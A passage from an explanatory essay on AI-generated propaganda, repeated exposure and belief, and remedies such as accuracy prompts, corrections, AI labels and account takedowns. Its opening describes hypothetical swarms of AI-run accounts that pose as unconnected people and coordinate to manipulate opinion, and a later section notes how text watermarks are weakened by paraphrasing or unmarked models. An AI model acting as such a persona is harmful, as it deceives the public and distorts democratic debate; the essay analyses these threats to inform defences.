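Future campaigns may need much less human direction. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, remember past exchanges and coordinate with little supervision. Each account could write in its own style, join a community and adjust its message to the replies it receives. Together, the accounts could make a fringe claim seem to be held by many unconnected people.

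Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that the components of fully autonomous swarms already exist, but that nobody has shown such swarms, as distinct from sets of AI personas that people still direct, to be in wide use. Their effect on belief is also uncertain. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, a headline did not become more believable when more people shared it, though a swarm that seemed to supply new experts or evidence might be more persuasive.

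### The case against alarm

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that how much misinformation people read depends on how much they want, and hardly at all on how much is available. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online across the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small, very active group reads most of them, and its members tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. More misinformation would change little unless these readers wanted more than they can already find.

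People also have limited time and attention, which mass-produced articles do not increase. Better writing would make little difference if most people never saw it. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain an advantage. Personalised messages still have to reach people, so a campaign must pay for advertising or build a network of accounts.

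Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a record number of elections in 2024. They conclude that AI did not have the large effects many had predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also judged AI's impact on those elections to be modest.

Much of this case has held up. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising arguments added less than half a point on average, and most audience figures from 2025 and 2026 are small. The 2024 elections are weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the models available then.

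The argument about demand works best for people who go looking for false stories, and less well when a campaign puts its claims in places people already visit. Bot Mutiny reports that an Iranian operation, which OpenAI disrupted in 2026, placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. People could come across those articles without looking for propaganda.

Distributing propaganda also takes a lot of writing. Someone has to pitch articles to editors, reply to strangers and keep fake accounts active. Language models reduce this work and can therefore increase reach somewhat, though nobody has measured how much.

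The estimate of 20 to 100 times concerns misinformation overtaking reliable news across the whole media system. A campaign could affect a close vote or a small community long before that happened. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and the one category-five operation targeted Latin America.

### From text produced to repeated exposure

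The extra text AI produces has to pass through several stages before it can increase belief through repetition, and researchers have measured some stages much better than others.

| Stage | What researchers have measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | AI companies see what operators request from their own models | Total output, including text from models that operators run themselves |
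| Published | DCWeekly's output rose 2.4 times | How much of the rise AI caused |
| Seen | View and follower counts, mostly low | How many of the viewers were real people |
| Seen repeatedly by the same person | Exposure to one human-run campaign in 2016 | The equivalent for AI-written campaigns |
| Believed | Survey experiments, with gains from near zero to about 28 percentage points | The effect on people scrolling through an ordinary feed |

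Repeated exposure has to be measured separately from total views. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, published more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voiceovers and collected 120 million views, an average of about 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless found little sign of genuine engagement. Even if every view was real, the total could come from 120 million people watching one video each or 1.2 million people watching a hundred each.

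Data from 2016 suggest that repeated exposure to propaganda can be very uneven. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, so the average person in that group saw about 230 times as many of them as the average person outside it. The study detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout. If AI-written campaigns reach people in the same pattern, most of the extra text will go to people who have already seen plenty of it, whom another repetition would affect least.

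Schroeder and colleagues reply that relying on human staff limited how fast the Agency could work and learn from its results, and that AI could remove those limits. A swarm that joined many communities might spread its posts more evenly. Platforms could check this from their own records by counting how often each user sees the same claim, but they would have to group posts by meaning rather than exact wording.

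## Accuracy prompts, corrections and AI labels as remedies

A platform that cannot keep a campaign's posts away from people can still try to weaken their effect by prompting readers to think about accuracy when they first see a claim, correcting the claim afterwards, or disclosing that AI wrote it. Accuracy prompts and corrections both address whether the claim is true, but AI labels usually do not, which probably explains their mixed results.

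### Judging a claim at first sight

The illusory truth effect nearly disappears when experimenters ask participants to judge the truth of each statement during the exposure phase. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect size (g) in these experiments at 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.03 to 0.23). It was 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task during exposure and 0.47 when they only read or listened.

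Those figures come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, 2025) ran two large experiments that differed only in the first task. In one, 527 people in an online panel read 60 claims about products with invented brand names. Labels marked some claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, and the advertising label did not significantly reduce the ratings of repeated claims (p = .052). Whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the claims they had read also made no difference.

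In the other experiment, 519 people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it. They later gave repeated and new claims similar ratings. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store their verdict with it and sometimes recall that verdict later, instead of relying on how easy the claim feels to process.

If so, the protection should fade as people forget their verdicts. Ye and colleagues conclude that it disappears after about two days, and Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the illusory truth effect had returned after a week. But Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that the protection survived a delay, though only for people with relevant knowledge. Nieman Lab reports that Brashier doubts the method would work reliably for political news, because people's knowledge of politics varies so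 much.

Knowledge may affect how long the protection lasts more than whether it appears. Judging the claims removed the effect even for Bell's invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, also found some protection with real news headlines, in two experiments with 575 people.

General warnings that some statements are false seem to do less. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for other features of the experiments. This is weak evidence against warnings, because for 162 of the 366 effect sizes the original papers did not make clear whether participants had been warned, and the team had to estimate it. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found in an experiment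 that warning people beforehand did reduce the effect.

The larger obstacle is practical, since no platform can ask its users to rate every post they scroll past. The method suits people whose job involves reading false claims, and Ye and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy prompts protected professional content moderators.

### Accuracy prompts on social media

An accuracy prompt is a request or reminder to consider whether a claim is true. Platforms can show one occasionally instead of asking users to judge every post. Most trials measure whether prompts reduce the sharing of misinformation, which is different from reducing belief in it.

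Lin, Garro and colleagues tested accuracy prompts as advertisements on Facebook and Twitter in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports the results. The Facebook trial covered 33 million users, and the ads cut misinformation sharing by 2.6% among those who had shared misinformation before. That trial tracked users for only an hour after the ad. The Twitter trial covered more than 157,000 users and found a reduction of up to 6.3% among past sharers who saw at least one ad.

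*Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which prompts reduced misinformation sharing by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points. Warning flags and links to related articles had no effect. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association reviewed earlier trials and found that prompts generally improved the quality of what people shared, but that the effect was small and some studies did not find it. Several prompts in quick succession seemed to work better than one.

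A 2.6% reduction would barely change the beliefs of someone who sees a claim often. On the curve from the text-message study, seeing a claim 9.74 times instead of 10 lowers a reader's belief by less than a hundredth of a point. But small reductions can compound when a claim spreads from person to person. If sharing falls by 2.6% in each round, the tenth round reaches 23% fewer people (1 − 0.974¹⁰). That calculation is optimistic because it assumes everyone in the chain responds as the past sharers did and that the effect lasts.

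Prompts also don't influence the accounts that a campaign runs itself, so they can only slow the spread of its posts among ordinary users.

### Corrections and "false" labels

A falsity cue is any signal that a claim is false, such as a correction, an unreliable source or a "false" label. When experimenters gave such cues during the exposure phase, the illusory truth effect reversed on average. Ye and colleagues estimated the average effect at −0.18, so people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Their breakdown suggests that the type of cue matters a great deal.

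| Cue that a statement is false | Effect sizes pooled | Illusory truth effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Label, such as "false" | 5 | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that…" | 10 | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
| Correction straight after each judgement | 2 | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 |
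| Correction after the whole exposure phase | 7 | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |

Later corrections worked best, perhaps partly because participants saw them closest to the time of the test. Some experimenters gave them at the start of the test phase, when participants could easily remember them. People on social media may see a correction days before they see the claim again, or may never see the correction.

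Labels did worst. The illusory truth effect looks smaller with a "false" label than with no cue, but the gap disappeared once Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the experiments. The adjusted change was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.38. Five effect sizes are too few to show whether labels work, and the interval is also consistent with labels removing two-thirds of the effect.

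The wording of a label may also matter. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* describes an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2018) in which repetition made false headlines in a Facebook format more believable, even when they carried a warning. The warning presented the headlines as disputed by outside fact-checkers, which leaves readers free to take either side. Ye and colleagues note that a more explicit "false" label eliminated the effect in another experiment.

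Ye and colleagues judge that repeating a false claim in order to correct it is less risky than researchers once feared. Corrections usually have to repeat the claim, and the worry was that this would make it more familiar and so more believable.

Paraphrasing is a more serious problem because a fact-check typically quotes one version of a claim, and a reader who meets another version has to recognise it as the same claim before the correction can help. This may be one reason rewording seems to make falsehoods harder to correct. Fact-checkers could address the underlying idea and quote several versions of it, and platforms could attach the correction to every post with the same meaning.

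Labelling only some of the versions might even do harm. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some headlines carry warnings, readers trust the unmarked ones more, a result they called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, give the figures from the first of those experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, a warning lowered ratings of a marked headline by 0.032 and raised ratings of unmarked ones by 0.011. If a platform marks a share s of false headlines, the average change in their ratings is

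−0.032s + 0.011(1 − s),

which is zero when s is about 0.26. A platform that caught fewer than a quarter of the variants would then increase belief in the falsehood overall. This treats the extra trust as constant, although readers who see very few warnings would probably draw less from their absence.

### Labels that disclose AI origin

A provenance label tells people how a piece of content was made, for example that AI generated it. Software that creates an image can automatically record this information in the file. An image generator can also add a pattern to the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. A screenshot loses the record, but the pattern may survive.

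Text is harder to mark. Copying a paragraph into a post drops any record stored in the file, and plain text has no fine detail in which to hide a pattern. Developers can make a model favour certain words, which leaves a statistical trace that software can detect in a long passage. Short posts contain too little text for this to work well, and paraphrasing weakens the trace. A propagandist who runs a freely available model can leave the marking out. Detectors that look for unmarked AI text do not make up for these weaknesses, as the tests by Dash and colleagues showed.

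Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, even when readers believe the label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of those who received a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change this shift, how accurate the message seemed or how willing people were to share it. Describing the AI as an expert may have made the label more reassuring than the plain notice a platform would use.

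Other experiments suggest that AI labels affect credibility but don't reliably help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

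In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 write eight health posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, four accurate and four misleading, and randomly added a red notice that the text was AI-generated. Among 433 participants, the notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of misleading posts.

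Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. A simpler possible explanation is that the notice just made readers less certain of their first impressions. The researchers chose accurate posts that people already found credible and misleading ones that people already doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle and produce the same pattern. An experiment with equally plausible true and false posts could distinguish between the two explanations.

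AI labels have worked better on images. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Some participants saw three of the AI images labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". All participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels lowered these ratings by slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

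The labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations. In separate analyses of real photographs and unlabelled AI images, the increase was significant only for real photographs, where greater trust is an improvement. Greater trust in unlabelled AI images would be a problem, because platforms will miss many of them, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the effect differed between the two kinds of image.

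The contrast between images and text makes sense because readers can infer more from an image's origin than from a text's. A photograph counts as evidence because a camera recorded the scene, so learning that AI made the picture removes much of the reason to believe that the event happened. A written claim can be true or false whether a person or AI wrote it. Readers who learn only that AI wrote a post must therefore guess what this implies about its truth, and their guesses depend on what they think of AI.

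Repetition can work against labels on images too. In the registered report *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found that people judged images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. If only some copies of a fake carry a label, the unlabelled copies could still make it more familiar.

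### What labelling laws cover

China has the broadest of these rules. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The content must carry a visible label and a metadata record, and the rules penalise removing labels or passing off human work as AI-generated.

The European Union's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated content, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Pawelczyk and colleagues say these duties are scheduled to start in August 2026. As adopted in 2024, Article 50 of the Act covers text published to inform people about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a human has reviewed if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

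These laws bind companies that want to operate legally. An influence operation that already hides who runs it has little reason to disclose which software it uses. The European exemption might cover a propaganda site such as DCWeekly if its editors reviewed each article and took responsibility for it.

### Removing accounts and disclosing a shared origin

Platforms can also remove networks of fake accounts for coordinated behavior. They have to show that one hidden operator controls the accounts, but they do not have to decide whether the claims are false or whether AI wrote them. When the wording varies, investigators have to rely less on matching text and more on other evidence, such as when the accounts were active and how they connect to each other.

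Removing misinformation helps most when it happens early. On the text-message curve, cutting a reader's exposures from 16 to 8 lowers belief by about 0.23 points, while preventing the first exposure lowers it slightly more, by 0.25. Removal does not undo exposures that have already happened.

A platform could therefore also tell people who saw the posts that one operation produced them all. This should help most when readers had mistaken the posts for independent evidence. In Connor Desai and colleagues' experiments, a series of new experts kept raising confidence, but such a series would add little confidence once readers learned that one operator had invented all the experts. The notice would probably do less against plain repetition, which worked just as well from a single person in Pillai and Fazio's experiments. To counter repetition too, the notice could name the false claims and explain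 what is wrong with them, much like the later corrections that worked best in Ye and colleagues' analysis.
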